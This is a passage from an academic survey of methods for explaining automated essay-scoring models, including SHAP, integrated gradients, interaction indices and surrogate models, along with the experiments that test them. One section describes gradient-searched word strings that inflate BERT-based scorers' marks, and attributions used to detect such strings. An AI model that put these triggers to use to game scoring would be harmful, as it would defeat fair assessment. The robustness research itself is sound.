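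Word-level marking works well for spelling. Suppose a student writes "becuase" and the model deducts half a point for every misspelled word. If the baseline is the correct spelling, deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the word −0.5, because the deductions are additive. The heatmap marks the word that contains the error, and readers can easily recognize it as a spelling error even though the heatmap doesn't label it as one.

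This doesn't extend to everything a rubric lists under conventions. Whether "there" should be "their" depends on the neighboring words, and if a rubric allows occasional errors, the rater has to judge how many there are. Hemenway and Wolfe measured the consistency of verb tense as the share of a response's verbs in the most common tense category, which is a property of the whole response rather than of any single verb.

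### Three rules with the same values

A word-level explanation, almost by definition, gives each token one number for one score. Software can produce further lists of these numbers, such as one for each possible mark, but each list has the same form. One can determine by calculation whether such a list can reveal the rule behind a score.

Take the small rule from the previous section, which required both a fact and a link, and add two others:

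$$f = 2x_1x_2, \qquad g = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

Under $g$, the fact and the link earn one point each, while under $h$ either one alone earns two points. A response with both the fact and the link scores 2 under every rule, and an empty response scores 0.

The previous section showed that Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 1 to the fact and 1 to the link under $f$. Under $g$, each adds 1 in either order, so both Shapley values are 1. Under $h$, whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1 over the two orders. Integrated gradients also give 1 under both functions, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ along the path is 1 for $g$ and $2-2\alpha$ for $h$, and both integrate to 1.

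| Rule | Value of fact | Value of link | Cost of removing either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$: both required | 1 | 1 | 2 points |
| $g$: one point each | 1 | 1 | 1 point |
| $h$: either is enough | 1 | 1 | nothing |

The heatmap is identical in all three cases, but a student who leaves out the link would lose all, half or none of the marks, depending on the case. The score doesn't distinguish the cases either, since it is 2 in each.

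Word-level attributions cannot fully specify a scoring rule because there are too few of them. Two pieces of text can be present or absent in four combinations, and a scoring rule assigns a score to each. The baseline score and two attributions supply only three numbers, which are not enough to determine all four scores. With 20 words, there are more than a million combinations but only 20 attributions.

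Deleting one piece at a time distinguishes these rules because it measures the loss of points shown in the last column. But it can't distinguish $h$ from a rule that gives every response 2 points, since both pieces get 0 under either rule. LIME with equal weights gives 1 and 1 for all three rules, although its constant term differs between them and its fit is exact only for $g$. A user who checks the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues advise, would learn that the pieces interact under $f$ and $h$.

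If scoring models added up contributions from separate words, SHAP values would recover the model's own coefficients, and the ambiguity between these rules would disappear. But *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that the transformer architecture, which BERT and most recent scoring models use, cannot represent such additive functions. The proof doesn't establish how far a particular scoring model departs from addition on ordinary student responses.

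Even with a known rule, word-level importance would not identify the quality being scored. When software deletes "because" from Response A, a model that scores reasoning, one that counts connectives and one that scores conventions could all lower the score by the same amount. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) consider attributions quite useful but note that they "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". Sundararajan co-invented integrated gradients, an attribution method.

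### The impossibility theorem

Even the premise about sensitivity may be too strong. Under $h$ each piece has a value of 1, yet removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so the values don't show what the score is sensitive to. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

They consider a user who wants to infer how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The user has the attributions and may interpret them in any way she likes. According to the theorem, she can do no better than random guessing in the worst case if these conditions hold:

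- The method is complete, so its values add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's value comes from its own function.
- The inputs are continuous, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, a requirement that neural networks easily meet.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, but a method with these properties can give the same attribution to two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature. Suppose two models have a single feature, and both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 2 at the input $x = 1$. Completeness forces the attribution to be 2 for both. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, while the second's rises to 3 at $x = 0.75$, falls back to 2 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. A small increase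 in the feature from $x = 1$ therefore raises the first output and lowers the second. A rich class of models contains many such pairs, because a network can change its behavior between the baseline and the input without changing its output at either point.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail this badly, but not how often they do so on the models people actually train. It doesn't undermine attributions for linear models, the use of plain gradients to predict the effect of very small changes, or running the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question first and then querying the model on inputs that answer it. For the school-day question, replacing Response A with Response B is such a query.

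The theorem has limited application to essays. It assumes features that vary continuously, whereas words are either present or absent, and the paper's experiments use tables and images. Token vectors vary continuously, but no essay corresponds to a vector halfway between two words. The three small rules are more direct evidence about words. The theorem also concerns how an output changes near an input, not whether the model judged relevance or counted connectives.

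Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all functions that give the observed output and keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random noise, than the original set. By this test, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative if the trees are known to be shallow. Gradient explanations are informative if there is a limit on how steeply and sharply the function can change.

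Their results are for tabular data, but they also suggest a fix that a testing agency could try. A developer can guarantee that the explanation for one input also holds for every input near it. For Response A, this might mean showing that the word values stay about the same when the student's wording changes slightly. This would rule out models that behave erratically near Response A, but it would leave many that behave smoothly and still reward the wrong quality.

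### Attributing each criterion separately

The simplest of several defenses of word-level explanations is that they can explain scores for individual criteria instead of the holistic score. If a testing agency trains one model to score reasoning and another to score conventions, the word "because" gets a separate importance value from each. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, worked with separate scoring models for organization, main idea, support and language.

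If a word helps one trait and hurts another, its importance may end up near zero in a single heatmap, while a separate heatmap for each trait would show both effects. The trait labels also show the teacher that the 0.4 points for "because" belong to the reasoning score.

The label, however, comes from the raters' scores that developers trained the model to predict. If the reasoning model relies on connectives, its heatmap will highlight "therefore" under the heading "reasoning". Traits also tend to go together in student writing, so models for different traits may learn much the same thing. Hemenway and Wolfe found that separately trained models for Expression and Conventions shared 75 to 90 percent of their 20 most important measured features, although the weights differed.

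*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which concerns training language models to follow instructions, ties token values to criteria more directly. A separate model is given a named requirement and assigns relevance to the tokens that meet it or, if the response fails the requirement, to the tokens responsible for the violation. This would be convenient for feedback on essays. But the scoring model may have based its score on something other than these tokens, so the result could be plausible without being faithful, in the senses introduced earlier.

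### Spans and sentences

Another reply is that words are too small a unit. Stating a fact takes at least a clause, and a single attribution to the whole clause is easier to relate to the criterion "uses a relevant fact" than nine small attributions to individual words.

A mathematical result in *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) also supports this. The paper measures error as the difference between the sum of the values for a set of features and the output the model should give for that set. It shows that, for some simple functions with interacting features, every assignment of values to single features leaves an error, and the smallest possible total error grows rapidly with the number of features. Assigning values to groups of features can bring the error to zero if there is one group for each interacting term.

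The small rule $f$ shows how this works. Let the fact have value $a$ and the link $b$. The correct score is 0 for the fact alone, 0 for the link alone and 2 for both, so the total error is

$$|a| + |b| + |2 - a - b| \ge 2$$

No choice of $a$ and $b$ brings the error below 2. If we instead treat the fact and the link as one group with a value of 2, which counts only when both are present, the error is zero for every combination.

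The groups have to match the interactions, though, and groups made of sentences may not. Suppose a good model applies the school-day rubric exactly to Response A. The first sentence earns a point for the claim, the second earns one for the relevant fact, and the reasoning point requires all three sentences. The Shapley values are 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, because each sentence receives a third of the reasoning point. A teacher would see a low value for the sentence with "therefore" and might conclude that the reasoning was poor, although the response earned full marks for it.

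In Response B, the same model gives the sentences values of 1, 0 and 0. The claim is identical to the one in Response A and meets the same criterion, but its value falls from 4/3 to 1. Sentence values therefore don't correspond to rubric points, even when the model applies the rubric perfectly. Grouping all three sentences would solve the problem with the reasoning point, but highlighting the entire response wouldn't be useful.

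You et al. train a component to choose the groups, which may overlap and needn't consist of neighboring words. Their system then adds up the original model's predictions for each group. This produces a new model whose explanation is faithful by construction, so an agency that wanted that guarantee would have to report the new model's scores. Each group would still be a set of words with a number, and someone would have to read the words and decide whether they amount to evidence.

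### Interaction indices

An interaction index assigns numbers to combinations of words in addition to single words. For a pair $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of words already present, the basic quantity is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

This is the effect of adding both words, minus the effects of adding each one separately. With only a fact and a link, $T$ is empty, so the index is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$ for $f$, $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for $g$, and $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$ for $h$. The index distinguishes the three rules, which had identical word values.

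With more words, the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues averages this quantity over random orders, taking $T$ to be the words that come before both members of the pair. A single word's value is its effect when added to the empty response. Together, the single and pair values still add up to the score minus the baseline score:

| Rule | Fact | Link | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
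| $f$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $g$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $h$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Measuring interactions between words is the strongest reply to the argument, because relational criteria are about combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Ordinary attributions give "never" and "fails" positive values, even though both words are negative. The interaction between them shows that they are positive only as a pair.

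Calculating interactions for every pair of words takes many runs of the model. A 300-word essay has $300 \times 299 / 2 = 44{,}850$ pairs. Calculating the basic quantity for all of them with $T$ empty takes 45,151 runs, compared with 301 for deleting one word at a time. The averages need other sets $T$ as well. Pairs may also be too small. In the example with Response A, the reasoning point depends on three sentences, and a Shapley–Taylor index limited to pairs splits it into a third of a point for each of the three pairs. Including triples of words would add 4,455,100 groups for a 300-word essay.

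Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by computing interactions only among words with high individual attributions. This can exclude words whose effect on the score depends on other words. Suppose "therefore" lowers the score by one point when no fact supports it and raises it by one point when one does. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0, so a filter based on that value would remove it.

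Kang and colleagues instead assume that most interactions are negligible. Their method uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, then reconstructs the few large interactions from the model's outputs. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and on long inputs it predicted the effects of masking up to 20 percent better than methods without interactions. With their settings, a 300-word essay would still take roughly 30,000 model runs. Masking whole sentences instead of words greatly reduces the computation, as it did for Shapley values, and Kang and colleagues did this for one of their question-answering datasets.

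Different indices also give different results. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several on a review whose writer was "completely blown away" by a film. Three of them give the pair "blown" and "away" a value between 0.29 and 0.35, which makes sense because the phrase means something that neither word means alone. But the Shapley–Taylor index ranks "the" and "first" next, at 0.19, and that pair corresponds to no obvious quality of writing.

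*ProxySPEX* (2025), the follow-up to SPEX, describes its task as finding which combinations of inputs matter, and leaves how the model computes with them to research on the model's internals. In Response A, the good model has an interaction of 1 among the three sentences, equal to the point awarded for reasoning. A model that awards this point to any response with a claim, a factual sentence and a "therefore", relevant or not, has the same interaction. In Response B, the interaction is 0 for the good model but still 1 for the other.

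## What experiments show about highlighted words and sentences

The crude scoring model described earlier gives points for "because" and "therefore". Suppose a teacher marks the words in Response A that she thinks justify its score, and chooses "their body clocks shift". An accurate attribution for the crude model highlights the two connectives, so it has no overlap with her choice. The scoring model is at fault here, but the overlap could be just as low if a poor attribution method misdescribed a good scoring model, or if the teacher had marked the wrong words. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the overlap alone, so they learn more when they also change the response and score it again.

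### Essays reduced to their highlighted words

In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to two neural essay scorers. The essays came from ASAP, a public collection of high school students' responses to eight prompts. One scorer, SkipFlow, was designed to capture how the ideas in an essay flow together. The other, a memory network, stores sample responses for each score and uses them to score new essays. Both agreed fairly well with human raters, with average QWK values of 0.764 and 0.78.

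Early heatmaps looked odd. SkipFlow gave little or no value to text after the first 30 percent of an essay. The memory network spread its values over the whole text, but the words with the highest values included "to", "of" and "are". On a prompt about censorship in libraries, the network gave "shelves" and "libraries" negative values.

A high value for "of" could mean that the attribution is wrong or that the scorer depends on "of". To find out, Parekh and colleagues deleted the words with the lowest values and scored the essays again. Their detailed figures are for a prompt that asked for a story about patience, scored from 0 to 30. Deleting a fifth of the words lowered SkipFlow's score for 18 percent of the essays and the memory network's for 32 percent, in both cases by an average of about 1 percent of the scale. SkipFlow needed an average of about 31 percent of an essay's words to get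 within one point of the original score, and the memory network needed about 51 percent.

They also started with an empty essay and added the words with the highest values first. With 20 to 40 percent of the words, both scorers reached 85 percent of their original QWK. SkipFlow gave one complete essay 20 points out of 30 and gave 21 to an unreadable string of the essay's highest-value words. The memory network gave both versions 18. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup scoring".

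These results mostly support the attribution method and reflect badly on the scorers. Removing words with low values had little effect on the scores, as it should if the values are right, but a human reader would mark down an essay that had lost half its words. The scorers also failed tests that don't depend on attributions. Shuffling every word in an essay changed SkipFlow's scores by about 7 percent and the memory network's by about 1 percent.

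The evidence about the memory network is weaker than it looks, though. When Parekh and colleagues removed all the words, its scores fell by an average of only about 20 percent of the scale, or six points out of 30. If a model scores an empty essay that high, its scores will also seem to change little when a few words are removed. This affects the heatmaps too, because the researchers used an empty essay as the baseline and assumed that it scores 0. If it scores well above 0, the word values don't add up to the whole score.

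The rankings may also be unstable. Deleting the lowest-ranked fifth of the words and adding words from the top of the ranking until 80 percent are in place both leave 80 percent of the essay. Yet deletion hardly changed SkipFlow's scores, whereas addition raised them for 80 percent of the essays, by an average of 8 percent of the scale. Parekh and colleagues point out that the word values change after every edit, so the two procedures need not keep the same words. The attribution method ranks the words of one particular text, and the ranking may no longer hold once someone revises that text.

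The paper's title comes from a test with false statements. When the researchers added one at the beginning of an essay, SkipFlow raised its score from 24 to 25 and the memory network left its score at 18. About 70 percent of the words in false statements at the beginning were among the top fifth of the essay's words by value, compared with about 30 percent when the statements came at the end. The scorers are at fault here, since the heatmaps correctly show that the scorers reward the false statement or at least don't penalize it.

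Critics had suspected that essay scorers reward obscure vocabulary, because a program that generates nonsense in difficult words had obtained high marks. Parekh and colleagues gave their scorers 15 such essays. One essay received 22 and 18 points out of 30, but the memory network's word values were negative for "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and positive for "establishment" and "celebration". The nonsense apparently scored well for other reasons. However, 15 essays is a small sample, and replacing the rare words with common ones would have tested the theory more directly.

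### Overstable and oversensitive scorers

The same group extended this work in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021). They added a scorer based on BERT and used at least 100 essays for each of the 24 combinations of scorer and prompt. They call a scorer overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its score, and oversensitive if small changes affect it a lot.

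The BERT scorer was also overstable. Its QWK stayed within 95 percent of the original after the researchers removed a quarter of the words, again starting with the lowest values. Replacing the top and bottom tenth of the words with similar ones changed its scores by 3 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for SkipFlow.

Most of the BERT scorer's attribution went to the special tokens that the software adds to mark the boundaries of a text. No student wrote those tokens, so the heatmap is useless to a teacher. It may still be faithful to the model, because models of this kind often collect information about the whole response in such a token. The choice of baseline may also explain the result. Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any token that is the same in the essay and the baseline. If the baseline had kept the special tokens, all the attribution would have gone to the student's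 words, whereas with a baseline of zeros some can go to the special tokens.

Singla and colleagues also checked whether the scores should have changed. They showed 50 altered essays from each test to two raters with more than five years of experience in language testing. For every overstability test except word replacement, the raters agreed completely that the score should fall, often because they could no longer understand the text. For word replacement, they said it should fall in 78 percent of cases. Raters can agree more easily on whether a score should change than on which words to highlight, and their judgments here leave little doubt that the automated scorers were at fault.

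To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. They started with "the" repeated several times, then used the scorer's gradient to replace each word in turn with one that pushed the scores of a batch of essays in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one prompt raised SkipFlow's scores by half the scale on average. The human raters thought essays with such additions deserved slightly lower scores.

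Singla and colleagues write that as few as three words can change the scores of about 99 percent of essays, but their detailed results vary more than this suggests. For the BERT scorer, adding three words raised the scores of 46 to 89 percent of the essays, depending on the prompt, and adding twenty raised the scores of 61 to 95 percent. Some effective words were rare in the training essays and happened to occur mostly with one score, and the scorers had learned this accidental pattern. "Homesickness", for example, occurred mostly with the top mark on one reading question.

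The attributions made the added words easy to detect, since these had about three times the value of words in a normal essay. A detector that received only the word values identified altered essays with 94.3 percent accuracy, even though it had not been trained on the strings in the test. Word values can therefore help an agency choose which essays to send to a human rater, even if they can't show which criterion the scorer applied.

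The detector's flags would be wrong more often in practice than in the test, where half of the essays were altered. Suppose 1 in 100 students cheats this way and the detector correctly classifies 94.3 percent of both altered and honest essays. In 10,000 essays, it would flag about 94 of the 100 altered ones and about 564 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

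### Overlap with human justifications

Törnqvist and colleagues examined whether the highlighted words are the ones a human grader would choose, which neither of these studies did. They used exam answers from a data mining course at Stockholm University and fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to classify the answers as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Two annotators with degrees in the subject then selected the phrases and sentences that justified their own labels for 200 answers.

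The researchers ranked the sentences of each answer by SHAP and, separately, by integrated gradients. If the annotator's justification contained $k$ sentences, they took the top $k$ for a satisfactory answer and the bottom $k$ for an unsatisfactory one. They removed stopwords and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of words in both selections by the number in either. They counted an overlap above 0.5 as a match. Integrated gradients matched the annotator on 45 percent of the answers and SHAP on 46 percent.

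Törnqvist and colleagues conclude that the explanations agree with expert judgment to some degree. That degree is hard to judge because they don't report how often randomly chosen sentences would match. Suppose an annotator and a program each choose a third of the words in a long answer at random. On average, they would share a ninth of the words and together cover five ninths, an overlap of about 0.2. Both methods exceeded an overlap of 0.1 on more than 90 percent of the answers, but random choices would often do so too. The threshold of 0.5 is more demanding, but if the annotator picks two sentences from a three-sentence answer, a random choice of two still has a one in three chance of matching exactly.

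People also disagree about which words justify a grade. In a trial with 20 answers, the two annotators' justifications agreed with an F1 of 0.81, using the same threshold. The attribution methods scored 0.62 and 0.63. If the researchers calculated F1 the same way for the annotators and the methods, the annotators matched each other on about 68 percent of the answers, which would be a fairer target for the program than 100 percent. In the main experiment, each annotator worked on a separate set of 100 answers, so nobody can tell which mismatches reflect one person's taste.

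Failing answers pose a further problem for this standard because neither an annotator nor a heatmap can mark missing content. The annotators' justifications for unsatisfactory answers still averaged 48 words. Annotators may have marked some of those words only because the text contained nothing closer to a reason.

The study therefore doesn't show what caused the mismatches. Switching between SHAP and integrated gradients made almost no difference, which suggests that the choice between them is not the main cause. However, both methods used the same steps to turn token values into sentence values, so those steps could have contributed. The classifier may also have relied on different words from the annotators, or the annotations may be too subjective. The researchers could have distinguished between these possibilities by deleting the highlighted sentences and running the classifier again,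 but they measured only plausibility.

They also suggest that highlights could help graders work faster without losing trust in the result. But graders may trust a score that is wrong. The classifier recognized only 67 percent of the unsatisfactory answers and passed the rest. For each answer it wrongly passed, the program can still highlight the sentences that count most in the answer's favor, and a grader who finds them convincing may become more confident in the wrong grade. An experiment on trust would need to include such cases and check whether people trust correct scores more than incorrect ones.

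### Sentences from classroom transcripts

The most detailed recent test scored teachers rather than students. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 15-minute segments. A trained observer had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for quality of feedback, which includes whether the teacher builds on answers, prompts students to think further and clears up misunderstandings. The researchers trained on 4,775 segments and tested on the other 1,230.

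Bueno and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned scoring models of the BERT family with nine language models prompted to score, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. For the BERT-family models, SHAP gave each sentence a value. Each language model scored a segment, then received it again with numbered sentences and had to list the ten that had most influenced the score. Bueno and colleagues call these lists rationales, although they contain no written reasons.

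The prompt for the lists presents the score as an expert's, even though a model had predicted it, and asks which sentences influenced that score. A language model that follows this prompt will look for sentences that could explain an expert's rating, and these may not be the sentences that affected its own score a moment earlier.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the top ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the segment after each removal. For comparison, they also removed random sentences of similar length. The table gives the total drop in score for the six models with both figures, calculated as ten times the average drop per sentence that Bueno and colleagues report. A negative number means the score rose.

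| Scoring model | Source of the ranking | Standard deviation of the model's scores | Drop after ten ranked sentences | Drop after ten random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Its own list | 1.13 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 1.60 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
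| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the language models' lists. The raw drops don't show this clearly, because the largest, 0.39, is for Qwen with its own list. But Qwen's scores also vary much more from segment to segment. Divided by the standard deviation of each model's scores, the drop is about 0.8 for BERT large and ALBERT base, 0.3 for DeBERTa and Qwen, and 0.1 or less for the other two.

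The order of the sentences is better evidence for SHAP. For BERT large, the top sentence lowered the score by 0.080, the second by 0.055 and the third by 0.043. The drops kept shrinking at every step, to 0.014 for the tenth, as they should in a ranking by influence. Qwen's top sentence lowered the score by only 0.031, while the step to the tenth lowered it by 0.141, more than a third of the total, even though the model was supposed to have put its most influential sentences first.

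SHAP had an advantage in this test, however, because it calculates its values from how the score changes when sentences are removed, which is also what the test measures. The language models could not try deletions before making their lists, so SHAP's win is not surprising.

The two kinds of explanation hardly agreed. Across the nine language models, 8.5 percent of the sentences in either SHAP's top ten or the language model's list appeared in both, which is between one and two sentences per segment. The rank correlation was only 0.06. In a segment of 100 sentences, two random lists of ten would share one sentence on average, so the agreement may be little better than chance. Teachers' sentences made up 74 percent of SHAP's lists and 79.5 percent of the language models' lists, but teachers spoke about 70 percent of all the sentences to begin with.

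In randomly chosen examples, the sentences the language models selected included "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side," in which a teacher restates a student's reasoning, the sort of thing the rubric asks for. The sentences SHAP selected for the fine-tuned models included "635." and "1, 2, 3." The language models' selections would probably be judged more plausible, but Bueno and colleagues didn't test this because they had no human annotations of important sentences. If SHAP correctly identifies what influenced the fine-tuned models' scores, its strange selections point to a problem with those models.

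There are good reasons to doubt the models. The best of them, DeBERTa V3 large, was off from the observer's rating by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every segment the same middle score. Its mean squared error was only slightly better, at 1.31 compared with 1.35. The best prompted model was off by 1.02 points on average. As Bueno and colleagues say, the fine-tuned models outperform the prompted ones, but they do so mostly by staying close to 4. DeBERTa's SHAP values explain small departures from the middle of the scale that have little to do with the observer's rating. Some of the error may be noise in the ratings, but only one observer rated each segment, so nobody can tell how much.

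The fine-tuned models' design also limits what they can judge. Each one encodes every sentence separately, combines the sentence vectors into a weighted average and applies a linear regression head. If $h_i$ is the vector of sentence $i$ and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1, then

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The segment's score is therefore a weighted average of separate sentence scores. "What happens to 6?", another of SHAP's picks, gets the same sentence score whether it follows a correct answer, a mistake or a long silence, though its weight can change. A rater would want to know what came before the question, because good feedback depends on what the student has just said. SHAP can't reveal a judgment about how two sentences relate if the model has no good way to make one. The formula also helps to explain the small drops in the table, since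 one sentence among a hundred seldom changes an average much.

Finally, the researchers swapped the explanations between the two kinds of model. Removing the sentences chosen by the language models had much less effect on the fine-tuned models than removing those chosen by SHAP. Removing SHAP's top sentence often changed a language model's score considerably, but removing more sentences after that had little effect. Bueno and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP's explanations transfer to other models. The small effect of the later removals suggests that mainly the top sentence transfers, and the rest of the ranking may be specific to the model it came from.

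### Scoring the sentences themselves

If a scorer's total depends on sentence scores anyway, one could train a model to report them. Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) take this approach to essays in *Through the Sentence Lens*. They argue that existing explanation methods are either counterintuitive or too complex for the classroom. The complaint that they are counterintuitive concerns plausibility, not faithfulness.

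Training a model to score sentences normally requires sentence scores, but raters usually score only the whole essay. Mora Melanchthon and colleagues therefore derive a pseudo score for each sentence from the raters' essay score, using ablation. Ablation means removing parts of something to find out what they contribute. They train sentence-level models on the pseudo scores, then compare these models with ordinary essay scorers on ASAP and a second dataset, MEWS. They also compare the sentence-level output with human judgments, which is essential because no rater assigned the pseudo scores, and a model could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the sentences.

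The results show a trade-off between detail and performance on whole essays. For language quality, most of the sentence-level models performed about as well as the essay-level scorer. For content, the approach worked better on prompts with shorter texts. This fits the earlier distinction between local and relational criteria. For example, a model that reads sentences separately has to give the last sentence of Responses A and B the same score. Longer essays have more sentences that depend on others. This suggests that content scoring fell short because the model scored sentences separately, although poor pseudo scores could have contributed.

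## Explaining scores by measured features of the writing

A model that scores sentences separately can't measure how well they fit together, and a heatmap of words can't show it. But software can measure some properties of a whole response, such as the average length of its clauses or the number of words that neighboring sentences share. An explanation built on these measurements might attribute the loss of half a point to short clauses. This explanation is closer to the language of a rubric than a highlighted "because" is, if the measurements capture what their names suggest.

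### Scoring models that read only measurements

In *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) explained a neural network's scores for writing style. They used 1,567 stories about patience by seventh graders, from the ASAP collection. Two raters had each given every story a style mark from 0 to 3, and the network learned to predict the sum. Language-analysis software calculated 1,592 measurements for each story. Kumar and Boulanger dropped those that barely varied and those that correlated strongly with another, which left 282. The network received only these 282 numbers, not the text, so SHAP could divide its score among them directly.

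The SHAP values revealed several faults in the network. A high word count raised scores by as much as 1.5 points and a low one reduced them by as much as 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 6. The network raised scores for sentence fragments and lowered the scores of essays that had none. It also gave higher scores to essays with few direct objects per clause, although varied sentence structure is one of the rubric's criteria.

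Some of the network's scoring faults came from the measurements it used. Raters gave one essay, a single, barely readable sentence, a 1, but the network gave it a 3. The software had found no grammatical errors in the essay. It had also missed the direct object in "broke my finger", which raised the score because the network scored essays higher when they had few direct objects. Another measurement, an index of lexical diversity, is always zero for texts of fewer than 42 tokens. The network penalized zeros heavily, so for short essays the index worked as a test of length.

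Kumar and Boulanger also tested how well the SHAP values described the network. For each essay, they set a random quarter of the measurements to zero, repeated this 500 times, and compared the network's new scores with those that the remaining SHAP values implied. For networks with two hidden layers, the SHAP values predicted only about 42 percent of the score changes larger than 0.1, and about 64 percent of the changes they predicted occurred. With six layers, the figures rose to about 52 and 73 percent. One likely reason for the missed changes is that SHAP values don't show how measurements interact.

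The same problem affects advice to students. One essay repeated its verbs from sentence to sentence. Changing only the measurement of verb repetition raised the predicted score from 3.47 to at most 3.65, but replacing the repeated verbs in the essay itself raised it to 3.98, presumably because the new verbs changed other measurements too.

Kumar and Boulanger's companion study, *Automated Essay Scoring and the Deep Learning Black Box* (2020), covered all four criteria in the ASAP rubric for these essays: ideas, organization, style and conventions. This time they removed every feature that directly counted words, leaving 397. They ranked the features by shuffling each one's values among the essays and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. The lists of the 20 most important features for each criterion contained 66 different features out of a possible 80, so the models for different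 criteria seemed to rely on mostly different features.

One important feature for Conventions still depended on text length. It was the number of different function words (such as "the" and "of") divided by the square root of the total number of function words. If half the function words in a text are different ones, a text with 36 of them gets 18/6 = 3 and a text with 100 gets 50/10 = 5. To reduce the influence of length, Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé undersampled the most common combinations of length and score when preparing the training data for their trait models. The correlation with word count was then between .44 and .55.

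### Surrogate models and fidelity

Most recent scoring models read text, not measurements, so SHAP can't divide their scores among clause lengths and cohesion. Researchers can work around this with a surrogate model:

1. Measure the chosen features of every response.
2. Run the scoring model on the same responses and record its outputs.
3. Train a simpler model to predict those outputs from the features.
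4. Check how closely it reproduces the outputs for responses that it did not train on.
5. If it reproduces them closely, rank the features by their importance in the simpler model.

This procedure doesn't use the raters' scores, because the surrogate has to reproduce the scoring model's behavior, including its mistakes. The surrogate covers all responses to a question, whereas LIME fits one around a single response.

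Step 4 measures fidelity. The usual statistic is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the scoring model's output for response $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the scoring model's outputs. Suppose the scoring model gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the surrogate gives them 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 5, so $R^2$ is 0.9. A surrogate that gave every response the mean would get 0.

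A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the original model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. The surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of .92. On the real costs, the network had an $R^2$ of .87 and the surrogate only .67, which was worse than the .78 of an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the small part of its behavior that the surrogate failed to copy.

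The same could happen with the question about the school day. Suppose a good scoring model has scored 1,000 answers, and the variance of its scores is 1. A surrogate reproduces every score exactly except for ten answers that, like Response B with its fact about lunches, include something irrelevant. It scores those ten 2 points too high. The squared errors add up to 40, so $R^2$ is 1 − 40/1,000 = .96. Yet the surrogate doesn't use relevance at all, so a ranking of its features would not show that the scoring model does.

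### Six scoring models and 61 features

Hemenway and Wolfe, whose trait-scoring models are discussed above, have made the fullest use of this method on student writing. Hemenway works for Pearson, which sells automated scoring and so has an interest in showing that its scores can be explained. Wolfe is at the University of Iowa's testing program. They built the models only for research, and nobody used them to report students' scores.

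The researchers used six DeBERTa models, one for each of the two traits on each of three prompts from grades 6 and 8. Each prompt had about 12,700 responses. They described every response by 61 features covering vocabulary, syntax, readability, cohesion, mechanics and fit to the task. Some features, such as average sentence length, came straight from the text. Others combined several simpler measurements under a name such as "evidence strength" or "analytical sophistication".

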